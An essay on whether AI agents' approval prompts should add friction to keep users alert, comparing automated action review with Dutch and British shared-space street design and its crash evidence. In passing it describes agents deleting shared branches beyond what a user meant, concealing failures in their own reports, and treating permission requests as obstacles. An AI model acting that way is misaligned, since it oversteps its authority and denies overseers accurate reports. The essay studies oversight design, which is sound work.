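# Should AI agents use friction to keep their users vigilant?

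## What agents ask of their users, and what friction means

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A person sets the task, and in many products the same person also oversees the work by reading a plan, allowing or refusing particular actions, and checking the result. Some designers want this oversight to take as little effort as possible, while others hold that people who only ever have to press a key soon stop looking at what they are approving.

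In an ordinary coding session, a developer asks an agent to find out why a web application's tests fail. The agent reads a few dozen files, which it can do without asking. It runs the tests, and the developer presses a key to allow the command. It edits a file, runs the tests again, and edits another file, and each time the developer presses the key. By mid-afternoon the developer has allowed forty such requests. In the forty-first, the agent asks to delete a directory called `data_old`, saying that stale files in it make the tests fail. The directory may be junk, or it may be a badly named directory where a colleague put the only copy of last year's customer records. The request appears in the same box as the other forty, and the developer can approve it with the same key.

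Such a request is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action. Whether the developer sees one at all depends on the settings. The AI company Anthropic documents several permission modes for its coding agent, Claude Code, and they would handle the deletion differently. In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, it deletes an ordinary directory inside the project without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model judges the command in the user's place, and it is instructed by default to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Another mode bypasses the checks and runs the command. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions, so many developers would never see the forty earlier prompts either.

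### Where a person can step in

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products prompt users to approve individual operations. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and described four other forms of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

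Developers can set limits before an agent starts work. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. A broader limit is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a read-only setting, one that allows edits within the project, and one with no restrictions. These limits take no effort from the developer during the session, but someone has to foresee the danger, and a developer who doesn't suspect that `data_old` matters won't write a rule to protect it.

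A plan shows the user more of the work at once than a request to approve a single action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes down what it intends to do, and normally it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The developer might see "remove stale data" in the plan and ask what that means. But the agent might not discover the directory holding that data until an hour after the plan was approved, in which case the plan would not mention deleting it. A user who approves each action would see the deletion before it happened, but would also have to answer a question every few minutes.

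The remaining two points depend on whether the user can still stop or undo the action. A developer who watches the agent's log can interrupt a long test run, but a deletion may finish before they can stop it. Reviewing the result works well for edited code, because version control keeps the earlier text and shows the changes line by line. Review comes too late for records that nobody had backed up or put under version control.

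### The terms

Seven terms recur in the argument about how demanding these moments should be.

| Term | Meaning | In the session |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Effort, delay or an extra step that a designer adds on purpose | The agent makes the developer describe the directory before deleting it |
| Vigilance | Sustained readiness to notice a rare event that calls for action | After forty harmless requests, the developer still notices the word "delete" |
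| Habituation | A weakening response to a signal that repeats without consequence | The fortieth box gets a glance where the first got a reading |
| Approval fatigue | The state in which people approve prompts without examining them, after many prompts | The developer allows the deletion without reading the directory's name |
| Catch rate | The share of harmful or faulty items that a reviewer stops | Of ten harmful deletions over a year, the developer refuses seven: 70% |
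| False alarm | A warning about, or refusal of, an action that was in fact acceptable | The developer refuses to delete a directory that really was junk |
| Base rate | How common harmful or faulty items are among all the items reviewed | One request in a hundred would destroy something the developer needs |

Habituation and approval fatigue overlap, but habituation is more general, since a person can also get used to a warning light or a ringtone that requires no approval. Approval fatigue is the version that matters for agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary guards. One sends a human reviewer five actions a day, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends five hundred, and the reviewer clicks through a malicious action late in the stream just like the actions around it.

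Catch rate, false alarms and base rate have to be read together. Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and stops 8 of those but also refuses 5% of the 990 acceptable ones, or about 50. Only 8 of the 58 refusals, or 14%, are justified. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and a share *f* of acceptable requests refused, the justified share of refusals is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If the base rate falls to one in a thousand and the developer judges as well as before, that share drops below 2%, while someone who approved everything would be right 999 times in 1,000. A high approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful reviewer of mostly harmless requests would also have one.

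The base rate of harmful actions also depends on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go beyond it. An automated reviewer refused 7 of those requests. Refusals are an imperfect count of harmful actions, but they make up about one in a hundred of the requests and fewer than one in a thousand of all actions. A person who had to approve every action would therefore be looking for something much rarer than a person who saw only the requests to leave the sandbox.

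### Three kinds of friction

Friction is an interruption or delay that someone designed, so an approval prompt counts as a little friction, but a slow test suite, however annoying, does not. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues that friction, which designers have usually treated as a flaw to remove, can be useful when it interrupts automatic behaviour or imposes a waiting period on a decision made in the heat of the moment.

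A countdown only delays the decision. The "allow" button stays grey for ten seconds, while the developer reads the directory's name, `data_old`, or looks at a phone. The wait might help someone who is about to act on impulse. It is less clear how it helps a developer who has no strong urge either way and is just answering the forty-first prompt of the day.

Other friction requires thought. The agent might ask the developer to state what the command will delete, with no answer on the screen to copy. Retyping a name that the prompt already displays would be a weaker form, since the developer can do that without thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect several such designs under the name "strategic friction". In one, users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. In another, users see the prompt "what assumption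 does this approval rest on?" at a high-stakes moment. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for steps like these, which make people think for themselves before they see or accept a machine's advice. Developers have to make this effort for acceptable deletions as well as harmful ones, so when harmful deletions are rare, nearly all of the effort goes into acceptable ones.

That is the reason for adding friction only when risk is high. An agent that did this would run the tests without asking and stop for approval before the deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a policy should consider: whether the user can reverse the action, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user meant, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done anything like it before in this setting. Deleting `data_old` is irreversible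 if no copy exists, and it is the session's first deletion. But it is also cheap and local, so a policy based mainly on cost and reach would allow it without a prompt. Some rule or model has to rate the risk before the developer sees anything, and if it rates a dangerous action as routine, the developer is never asked about it.

Risk-targeting determines when a prompt appears, but not what the user must do to respond. Even a rare prompt can be dismissed with a single keypress, or it can require a sentence of explanation.

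### Two answers

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that overseeing an agent should take effort, so that people stay attentive. They note that developers build agents to be flexible. Because no one can list every sequence of actions in advance, and some mistakes are irreversible, someone has to judge the work as it happens. But they argue that long use of automation wears away the attention and skill needed to do this: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

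Their remedy is friction at consequential moments, with limits that spare people routine questions. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI. They concede that users may dislike systems built this way.

The other answer is to have machines do the routine checking and the agent contact people rarely. Trębacz and colleagues write that "approval friction harms security." Frustrated users switch off the restrictions, write rules so broad that they permit any command beginning with "python", or approve commands they do not understand. OpenAI's alternative is to have a separate agent decide. The agent doing the work is under pressure to finish it and may treat a request for permission as one more obstacle, while the reviewing agent only has to decide whether the proposed action should run.

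Anthropic has taken the same approach. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated action check, a separate model or rule that allows or blocks an action without asking the user. In the company's own experiment, the check stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did. When the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, ordinary approval prompts return. Both companies sell agents that are worth more the longer they run unattended, so they have an interest in this approach. They also state its limits. OpenAI's team offers no guarantee of security, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

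Nobody here defends prompting the user before every action. They disagree partly about whether demanding prompts make people think or make them look for a way to turn the prompts off, and partly about what a machine can determine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", that is, old parallel versions of the code. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Wang and colleagues argue that some ambiguities of this kind cannot be resolved technically, because only the user knows the missing fact. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a check can work without establishing what the user meant if it blocks whatever the user did not plainly authorise. Such caution causes false alarms, and a check can still treat a vague remark as consent.

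Paying attention is not always enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, objects that agent products often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. A developer who reads the forty-first prompt carefully still won't know about the customer records if the prompt shows only a directory name.

Street design entered this debate through shared space, an approach that removes most signs, signals and kerbs so that street users work out among themselves who goes first. Its best-known advocate, the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, held that people take more care where a street feels less certain. Don Norman applied the idea to smart machines in *The Design of Future Things*, which Patient Safety Solutions summarised for hospital staff. *When individual experience isn’t enough* (Stephen,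 2018) presented shared space to interface designers as a case where the less comfortable design is the safer one, though whether such streets are safer is still disputed.

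## Theories of why uncertainty or effort might keep people alert

In 2001 Hans Monderman, who had investigated crashes before he redesigned streets, removed the traffic lights and nearly every other control from the Laweiplein, a crowded junction in the Dutch town of Drachten, and put in a grass circle and some fountains. Vanderbilt (2008) recounts in *The Traffic Guru* that Monderman liked to demonstrate the result by walking backwards into the junction with his eyes closed while the traffic went round him.

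Monderman put the drivers' care down to what he had taken away. Project for Public Spaces' *Hans Monderman*, a profile, quotes his view that a wide road with many signs gives drivers the message that "there's no need to pay attention to your surroundings". Without the signs, they have to watch other people. Ben Hamilton-Baillie, a British urban designer who promoted the idea with him, concedes that it lacks a formal theoretical framework (Hamilton-Baillie, in *Shared Space*, relies mainly on observation and case studies). For the idea to work, at least five things have to be true:

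- People notice that the street is dangerous.
- Noticing the danger makes them pay attention.
- Paying attention leads them to do the right thing.
- The effect lasts once the street is familiar.
- The work of paying attention falls on people who are able to do it.

In a 2007 critique of shared space, Methorst and colleagues objected that people may not recognise the danger or may respond to it incorrectly, and that the mistakes may harm the weakest people.

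### How the argument holds up on a street

Monderman took people's unease as a sign that the design was working. Engineering students surveyed residents of Drachten, who thought the new junction was more dangerous than the old one, although accidents had fallen. Monderman told Vanderbilt that if residents had not felt less secure, he "would have changed it immediately". But a driver can feel uneasy about a junction and still miss a cyclist. Edquist and Corben (2012), in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, note that drivers are poor at estimating true risk. Drivers slow down when they cannot see far ahead, but not enough to react in time to something emerging from the hidden area. Young drivers underestimate risks, overrate their own skill, and fail to adjust where they look when the road becomes more complex.

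People who do sense the danger may stay away. Edquist and Corben warn that blind or elderly pedestrians may avoid such streets altogether. They also report that drivers under heavy mental load settle at whatever speed feels comfortable, which may be too fast. This is a problem for a design that gives drivers more to work out. *How does Sustainable Safety relate to Shared Space?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes a rival Dutch approach, Sustainable Safety, which aims for recognisable and predictable roads. The idea is that a driver who recognises the kind of street knows roughly what to expect and has attention to spare for whatever doesn't fit. SWOV is cautious about the claim that uncertainty makes people pay attention. Its *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?* says that nobody has yet established scientifically that shared space is safer for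 either group.

Alert people can choose the right response more easily on a street than in most places, because slowing down helps with almost every danger. It gives the driver time to see what is happening and makes any crash less severe. Deciding who goes first is harder, since two people may both wait or both go. Some drivers will not slow down at all. Monderman estimated that 15 percent behave badly whatever the rules, and thought that no street design would change them. Edquist and Corben fear that a large minority of fast drivers could make fast driving normal, because many drivers in one study felt pressure from others to speed up.

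The effect may not last. Edquist and Corben report that people who know a railway level crossing well are less likely to look for trains and more likely to ignore a warning that one is coming, even though a train could kill them. But familiarity need not remove all caution. *Accident Models* (2011), an article in the ILO's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, describes an American study of narrowed traffic lanes. Drivers who knew the road slowed by 4.6 km/h, and drivers new to it by 6.7 km/h. The comparison is imperfect because the regular drivers may have been relying on their memory of the road at its old width.

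The burden falls more heavily on some pedestrians than on drivers. A blind pedestrian cannot make eye contact with a driver, a deaf one may not hear a bicycle approaching from behind, and one who walks slowly may not get out of the way in time. Drivers, whose care matters most to these people, have their cars to protect them.

### Risk compensation and the target level of risk

Monderman's hope depends on risk compensation, the theory that people adjust how carefully they behave to the danger they perceive. In a 2000 lecture reviewing the theory, Hedlund described its more familiar half, that people "use up" extra safety by acting more riskily. Shared space relies on the other half, that people take more care when a place seems more dangerous.

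The geographer John Adams did the most to connect the theory with street design. His *Risk compensation deniers* (2007) presents shared space as an application of it. He describes each person as having a "risk thermostat", a willingness to take risks that varies from person to person. Camden Cyclists' *Talk by John Adams* (2005) reports two of his illustrations. Acrobats behave differently when there is a safety net, and a child learning to walk balances the pleasure of getting it right against the pain of getting it wrong.

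On a street, many people make these adjustments at once, and one person's sense of safety can endanger others. Adams (2007), in *John Stuart Mill and the cream-buns theory of liberty*, argues that wearing seat belts leads drivers to put others at greater risk, and that seat-belt laws therefore shifted danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has disputed his case against the laws and told its readers not to believe such claims without credible evidence.

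The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk it is willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk. Homeostasis is a process that holds some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

According to the ILO Encyclopaedia article, drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and change how they drive to close the gap. Their combined driving produces the year's accidents, which affect how dangerous driving seems, and people adjust again. A slow heater makes the temperature in a house swing, but only resetting the thermostat changes the average. In the same way, Wilde held, wider lanes or better brakes cannot lower the accident rate per hour of driving for long. He argued that people have to want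 less risk, and he thought the most promising remedy was to reward them for accident-free performance.

Let the accident rate on a shared street be *r* = *d*/*c*, where *d* is how dangerous the street would be if everyone behaved as before, and *c* is how much care people take, starting at 1. Suppose that removing the kerbs and signals doubles *d*. If nobody reacts, accidents double. If Wilde is right, people double their care and *r* returns to its old value. A fixed target therefore gives us reason to expect the shared street to be as safe as the old one, but not safer. For accidents to fall, people must more than double their care. They might do so if the street seemed three times as dangerous as before but was only twice as dangerous. They would then triple their care, and *r* would drop to two-thirds of its old value.

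Monderman wanted residents to feel less secure than they were. On Wilde's theory, this gap between perceived and actual risk should close as people learn from experience that they overestimated the danger. Wilde thought this had happened in Sweden after the country switched its driving side in 1967, when serious accidents fell only for a time. So the strict version of the theory behind shared space implies that any safety gained from exaggerated fear will wear off.

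Much of the evidence for compensation supports something weaker than a fixed target level of risk. In New South Wales, car drivers went 3.2 km/h faster for every 30 cm of extra lane width. This shows adaptation, but not that the extra speed cancelled the whole benefit of the wider lane. Finnish researchers came closer to showing full compensation when they compared 548 km of road with new reflector posts against 586 km without them. They found that the posts raised speeds in the dark and did not reduce accidents per kilometre. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report some support from a simulation in which people overcompensated for a change in risk on specific driving behaviours. But nobody risks injury in a simulation, and overcompensating on some behaviours does not show that people hold their total risk steady.

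*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews studies of bicycle helmets, which had mixed results. One found that helmets had no effect on speed, while others found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced the harm from injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect. If cyclists always restored their old level of risk, that benefit should have disappeared.

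Another objection is that the target is hard to measure. Wilde attributes lower accident rates during high unemployment to a fall in the target. He may be right, but unless someone measures the target separately, he could explain any fall in accidents the same way. It is also unclear how a driver who may never have a serious crash would sense that the national accident rate had changed by a tenth.

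Monderman's argument depends on people slowing down enough, and still doing so once they learn how dangerous the street really is. It does not require them to have a fixed target level of risk.

### Why attention may fade

Adams also gives a good reason to expect the opposite. He describes offshore oil companies that tell their workers that established procedures rule accidents out. Because accidents are rare, workers go through the safety routines without taking them seriously. He asks why anyone would stay vigilant throughout a career for "something that is never supposed to happen".

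When harmful actions are rare, checking for them can take more time than it saves. Suppose that reading an approval prompt properly takes one minute, that a harmful action takes ten hours to repair, and that careful reading catches 80% of harmful actions. If one request in a hundred is harmful, reading a prompt saves 4.8 minutes of repair on average. If one in a thousand is harmful, it saves about half a minute, which is less than the reading takes, so a user who stops reading is making a reasonable choice. The average is a poor guide, however, when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's customer records.

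Theories of vigilance hold that attention also drops in people who are trying to stay alert. They might be tired, because sustained watching takes effort, or they might have learned from uneventful hours to expect nothing to happen. A break should restore a tired watcher, but a watcher who has learned to expect nothing will return from it with the same expectation. That person might need to encounter dangers more often, including harmless planted test cases.

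Users habituate to the signal itself, so they stop noticing a familiar box even when the text inside it changes. A designer could vary the box's colour or layout, but harmful requests would be just as rare as before. Prompting before every action makes both problems worse, because the user sees the same signal repeatedly and most of the requests are harmless.

Friction that requires thought is meant to break this routine. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for it partly on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. People mostly use fast judgement for routine decisions and do not easily switch in the middle of a task. A question they cannot answer by reflex might force them to switch. This explanation does not depend on fear of harm, so the friction could work even when users feel safe. But answering can become routine too, and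 a user who has been asked to explain deletions forty times may start pasting in a stock sentence.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem, which she called the "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, which leaves the operator least prepared when it matters most. The machine takes over the ordinary work, so the operator gets less daily practice but still has to handle the cases the machine cannot, which tend to be difficult. An alarm can bring the operator to the controls, but it does not restore lost skill, and the operator still has to work out what the machine has been doing before deciding anything.

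Bainbridge's and Monderman's arguments both imply that people become worse at making decisions when a system makes them instead. But Monderman gave the whole task back to drivers, who steer, brake and judge all the way across the Laweiplein. An approval prompt only lets the user veto work that the agent has done. Bainbridge's reasoning therefore supports removing traffic signals more than it supports adding prompts.

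### From the street to the approval prompt

Monderman could walk backwards into traffic because the drivers saw him. The hazards on an ambiguous street are visible, so a driver who pays attention will see the bicycle or the pushchair. But the prompt to delete `data_old` shows only a directory's name, so a user who reads it more carefully still can't tell whether the directory is safe to delete.

The text may also come from the agent requesting permission. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. The user then has to rely on the agent's description of a situation they cannot see.

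A prompt before every action also does not indicate which actions are dangerous, so the effort it adds is not directed at any particular action.

Drivers can respond gradually, easing off the accelerator to see whether a pedestrian stops before they brake or carry on. The pedestrian is watching too, and may step back if the driver makes a mistake. A user of an AI agent typically has to allow or refuse the whole action, while the agent produces steps faster than anyone can properly review them. Refusing everything that looks odd would be the closest equivalent to slowing down, but it would delay a lot of acceptable work. If the user wrongly allows a deletion, there may be nobody else who can stop it.

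Drivers also learn quickly from their mistakes. A near miss frightens them immediately, and they know what caused it. The developer might not find out about the lost records until a colleague looks for them three months later, or might never find out. Risk compensation depends on people having some sense of the danger they are in. When harm comes to light late or somewhere else, users have little basis for adjusting how careful they are.

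The user may not bear the harm either. A driver who misjudges the Laweiplein can be injured in the crash, though less easily than a cyclist. If the agent deletes customer records, much of the harm falls on the customers and on colleagues who have to rebuild the data. In Wilde's terms, the person choosing the level of risk bears only part of the harm. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the ten hours lost in the earlier example. Even when one request in a hundred is harmful, a minute's reading then saves the developer only about half a minute, although it saves everyone together 4.8 minutes.

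A risk-targeted prompt directs the user's attention to particular actions. In that respect it is more like a warning sign than a shared street, and Monderman's complaint about signs applies to it. He told Vanderbilt that people believe "everything that isn't forbidden is allowed". Users who get a prompt only for dangerous actions may likewise assume that everything else is safe, and stop reading the agent's plan or checking its result. This matters less if they weren't reading or checking before.

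A closer equivalent to Monderman's street would show the hazard itself. Before the deletion, the agent could display how many files the directory holds, when someone last opened them, and whether a backup exists. This would give the developer a reason to be uneasy without adding any work.

### Where the predictions differ

Each of these theories can explain why a user approved a single harmful action. They make different predictions about what happens over time and when the danger changes.

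| Theory | After hundreds of harmless prompts | After a harmful action comes to light | When the agent becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Care stays high while the danger still feels real | Care rises | Care falls by some amount |
| Target level of risk | Care falls if users had overestimated the danger, then levels off | Care rises if users had underestimated the danger | Users take more risks with the agent until total harm returns to its old level |
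| Fading attention | The catch rate falls even if the danger is unchanged | The catch rate recovers for a while | The catch rate falls further, because harmful actions are rarer |
| Bainbridge's argument | Users lose skill even if they stay attentive | Users look harder but judge little better | Users become less able to step in |

Counting only the harmful actions that users stop would not distinguish between these theories. Suppose a user stops 40% of harmful actions before a scare and 60% after it. If the share of acceptable actions the user refuses also rises, from 5% to 15%, the user may just have become more willing to refuse. If that share stays at 5%, the user has become better at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones. The difference matters less on a street, where a driver who slows down unnecessarily loses only a few seconds.

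The length of a study matters too. Tiredness can set in within an afternoon, and a night's sleep should cure it. Habituation depends on how many prompts a person has seen, so it could appear within a day for one user and take a month for another. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described is slower. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and occasionally ask them to do the agent's usual work themselves.

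## Street studies: what happened when signs and kerbs were removed

### Drachten and Haren

In 2000, when the Laweiplein was still a crossroads with traffic lights, it carried 1,407 vehicles an hour at the busiest time of day. By 2005 it carried 1,854, and the average delay had fallen from 50 seconds to between 15 and 30, depending on the route. Crashes also fell, according to the official evaluation and a later update, both of which Edquist and Corben reprint.

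| Period | Serious injury | Minor injury | Damage only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 26 |
| 1998–2000, just before the rebuilding | 1 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| 2001–2003, during the rebuilding | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 2004–2006, afterwards | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Nobody died in any of these crashes. Edquist and Corben also give yearly counts, which appear to be dated two years too early. If the dates are shifted to match the totals, there were 9, 13 and 9 crashes in the last three years of the old junction, and 1, 1 and 2 in the first three years of the new one. Traffic grew over the same period, so crashes per vehicle fell even more, from about 1.6 per million vehicles to less than 0.2.

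But when Monderman removed the lights, he also put in a roundabout. A roundabout bends every vehicle's path, so even inattentive drivers have to slow down. Gerlach and colleagues, who studied the junction in 2008, pointed out that crashes normally fall when a roundabout replaces traffic lights, and concluded that the gain in safety was "neither primarily nor exclusively attributable" to shared space. Separating the two effects would require comparing the Laweiplein with an ordinary roundabout, with signs and kerbs, that had also replaced traffic lights. The evaluation had no comparison site.

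Even the disappearance of injury crashes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old junction had only four in its last three years. If a roundabout alone halved the expected number to two, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none.

Another junction in Drachten, at Drift, Torenstraat and Kaden, is a better test because it got no roundabout. In 1998 the town removed the signals and signs and laid a level surface, leaving drivers to give way to anyone on their right. About 15,000 vehicles a day use the junction, and one arm is a cycle route that carries some 7,000 bicycles. In the four years before the change there were 20 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. In the eight years from 1999 there were 37, nine of them with minor injuries, and the injury crashes tended to involve cyclists. Total crashes per year hardly changed, but injury crashes rose from 0.25 to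 about 1.1 a year. The numbers are small, and if the risk of injury had stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Still, there is no sign here that removing the signals made drivers better at noticing bicycles.

The town also removed the signals at a nearby crossroads, but there it marked out cycle lanes and painted pedestrian crossings. The crossroads had 20 crashes in the six years before the change and seven in the first year after it. That was more than the town expected, so it cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h.

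The Dutch suburb of Haren had a better result after it rebuilt its main shopping street and two junctions in 2003, putting the road and the pedestrian areas on one level. Only about 8,000 vehicles a day use the street. Crashes fell from 35 in the three years before the change to 17 in the three years after, and crashes with injuries fell from three to none.

By 2013 the municipality of Smallingerland, which includes Drachten, had fifteen years of experience with such schemes. It commissioned an evaluation, *De opbrengsten van 15 jaar Shared Space* (2013), from NHL-Kenniscentrum Shared Space, a research centre devoted to the idea. The centre found that the schemes had demonstrably made people appreciate their streets more. It could not demonstrate that they had made traffic safer, and reported only a general impression that they had, based on greater attentiveness and lower speeds. Drivers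 anticipated more, the centre wrote, and felt more like guests. Its summary gives neither a figure for the change in attentiveness nor a method for measuring it.

The municipality often corrected a design after talking to residents, and sometimes it put signs back. Neighbourhood councils in the town campaigned for separate space for cyclists and pedestrians, while the surrounding villages were less keen on new rules. The centre also warned that some groups avoided these places because they felt unsafe. Its remedy included going out onto the street and taking anxious people by the hand until they gained confidence.

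### Eighteen sites and their crash records

Edquist and Corben, in a review written at Monash University in Australia, found crash data for eighteen sites, mostly Dutch or British. Crash rates at these sites were not consistently higher or lower than on comparable conventional streets, and they varied widely even among small places.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opeinde, Netherlands (whole village) | 32 crashes in 5 years, one of them fatal | 6 in 3 years, none with injuries |
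| Christiansfeld, Denmark (central junction) | An average of 3 crashes a year that killed or seriously injured someone | None in 3 years |
| Makkinga, Netherlands (two junctions) | 2 crashes in 4 years, none with injuries | 5 in 4 years, 2 with injuries |
| Oosterwolde, Netherlands (one junction) | 8 crashes in 5 years, none with injuries | 9 in 3 years, one with a serious injury |

Makkinga's record got worse even though the redesign also cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. Oosterwolde shows why reports of improvement need checking. Hamilton-Baillie had written, without giving a source, that serious accidents there had fallen. In Ashford, an English town that broke up its ring road in 2007 and 2008, a councillor announced in 2010 that the area had been free of accidents since its launch. But a local newspaper obtained police figures showing three crashes in 2009 and three in 2010.

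A Norwegian researcher, Sørensen, combined the results from 24 sites and found 17% fewer crashes, though the data were compatible with anything from a 40% fall to a 14% rise. Only six of the 24 sites were shared spaces in the full sense, and their results differed so much that Sørensen could not combine them.

Edquist and Corben blame much of this uncertainty on how the schemes were evaluated. Some evaluators had only a year or two of data after the change, and hardly any compared the site with similar streets nearby. Kensington High Street in London shows why that comparison matters. The street kept its signals, so it is not a true shared space, but the council removed railings and many signs, and tracked crashes in the rest of the borough too. In provisional figures, crashes fell by 48.6% on the street and 37.2% across the borough. Relative to the borough, the street improved by about 18%,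 much less than the near-halving in a simple before-and-after count.

Evaluators also rarely counted the people at risk. If half the cyclists switch to another route, crashes involving cyclists may halve even though each remaining cyclist is in as much danger as before. Official records usually leave out accidents without a motor vehicle, such as a cyclist knocking down a pedestrian or someone tripping over the textured paving that replaced a kerb.

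Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one, can also make a redesign look effective. If 100 identical junctions average four crashes a year each, luck alone will give about five of them eight or more in any given year. A council that rebuilds those five will, on average, see crashes at each fall from nearly nine a year to four, even if the new design does nothing.

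Haren's yearly crash count had a similar swing before the street was rebuilt in 2003. With the same two-year correction, it fell from 19 in 2001 to 7 in 2002. If the rebuilding had finished at the end of 2001, people would have credited the design with that fall.

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the fall in crashes at the Laweiplein, which averaged nine or ten a year over the six years before its redesign and little more than one a year afterwards. Regression can also make a design look worse than it is. The junctions in Makkinga and Oosterwolde had no injury crashes before they were redesigned, so their injury records could only stay the same or get worse.

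### Who took care in Ashford

Crash counts do not show whether drivers or pedestrians are the ones avoiding collisions. To study this directly, Moody and Melia, in *Shared space – research, policy and problems*, filmed Elwick Square, the centrepiece of the Ashford scheme, in early 2011. Up to 850 vehicles an hour cross the square, which has a level surface of granite blocks, no kerbs and a 20 mph limit. In the main part, nothing stands in the open except lamp posts. "Courtesy crossings" where the roads enter the square invite people to cross but do not oblige drivers to stop.

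Before filming, the researchers divided the square into an open middle, an outer strip where a pavement would normally be, and the courtesy crossings. They recorded 281 pedestrian movements and excluded those that stayed within the outer strip, which left 179 crossings. In 56% of these, people walked round the edge of the square. Most people used the courtesy crossings even though that made their walk longer.

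When a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way first in 72% of cases. In 52% of all conflicts the pedestrian stood and waited until the traffic had passed, and in 20% the driver then gave way as well. Even at the courtesy crossings, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts. People ran in 17% of all crossings and in 24% of those through the open middle.

Moody and Melia also interviewed 144 people, stopping every fifth person who passed on three weekdays. Of these, 72% said they worried about sharing the square, 78% felt they had less priority than vehicles, and 64% would have preferred ordinary pavements and signal crossings. Among the 124 who compared it with the old layout, 80% had felt safer before, when the square was part of a one-way ring road with guardrails. A minority liked the change, and one said the open space made it easier to see the traffic.

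Women reported anxiety more often than men (91% against 58%), and nearly all the women thought that vehicles had priority. One parent no longer let a child walk to school alone. Several people knew others who avoided the square. Since the researchers could only interview people who were there, their figures probably understate how many found it frightening.

Crashes could also fall because fewer people cross the square. Suppose 1,000 people a day cross the middle, and one crossing in a million ends in a collision. There will be a collision roughly every three years. If 600 of those people switch to a safe route around the square, collisions will fall by 60% even though drivers are no more careful. A count of the harmful actions that users approve when prompted has the same weakness, because it also falls when users switch the prompts off.

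Monderman's theory was that uncertainty would make drivers careful, but in Ashford's Elwick Square much of the care seems to have come from pedestrians, who were certainly paying attention. At the Laweiplein, too, most pedestrians kept to the courtesy crossings, and some hurried across. Pedestrians made up only 10% of respondents to the survey done after the Laweiplein was rebuilt, so it gives little idea of how they felt.

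Pedestrians are more likely to keep to the edge of the street when traffic is heavy. Edquist and Corben describe British research on streets that pedestrians share with buses. With most traffic moving at no more than 32 km/h, people stopped using the centre of the street once more than 200 vehicles an hour came through. Elwick Square had about four times that flow, and the Laweiplein nine times. Keeping to the edge didn't reliably protect people. In the same research, potential conflicts became rarer but collisions became more common, perhaps because drivers no longer expected anyone to step out.

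Moody and Melia studied one square, did not measure speeds, and had no film of the old layout. Pedestrians may have given way just as often on the ring road, although signals would sometimes have stopped the traffic for them. Their results agree with those from other places. A study of ten British sites by MVA Consultancy for the Department for Transport also found that pedestrians gave way more often than drivers at most of them.

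The two studies also disagree about pedestrians' routes. MVA reported that all 30 pedestrians it observed in Elwick Square followed a "desire line", the route a person would take if nothing were in the way. But MVA drew the lines after seeing where people walked, so if fear of traffic had already changed their routes, it would have counted the detours as free choices.

Moody and Melia note that British advocates also left out the separate routes that were part of the Dutch arrangement. The towns where Monderman worked keep many cyclists and pedestrians apart from general traffic, with cycle bridges for example, so people there have a choice of route.

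### Blind pedestrians and British policy

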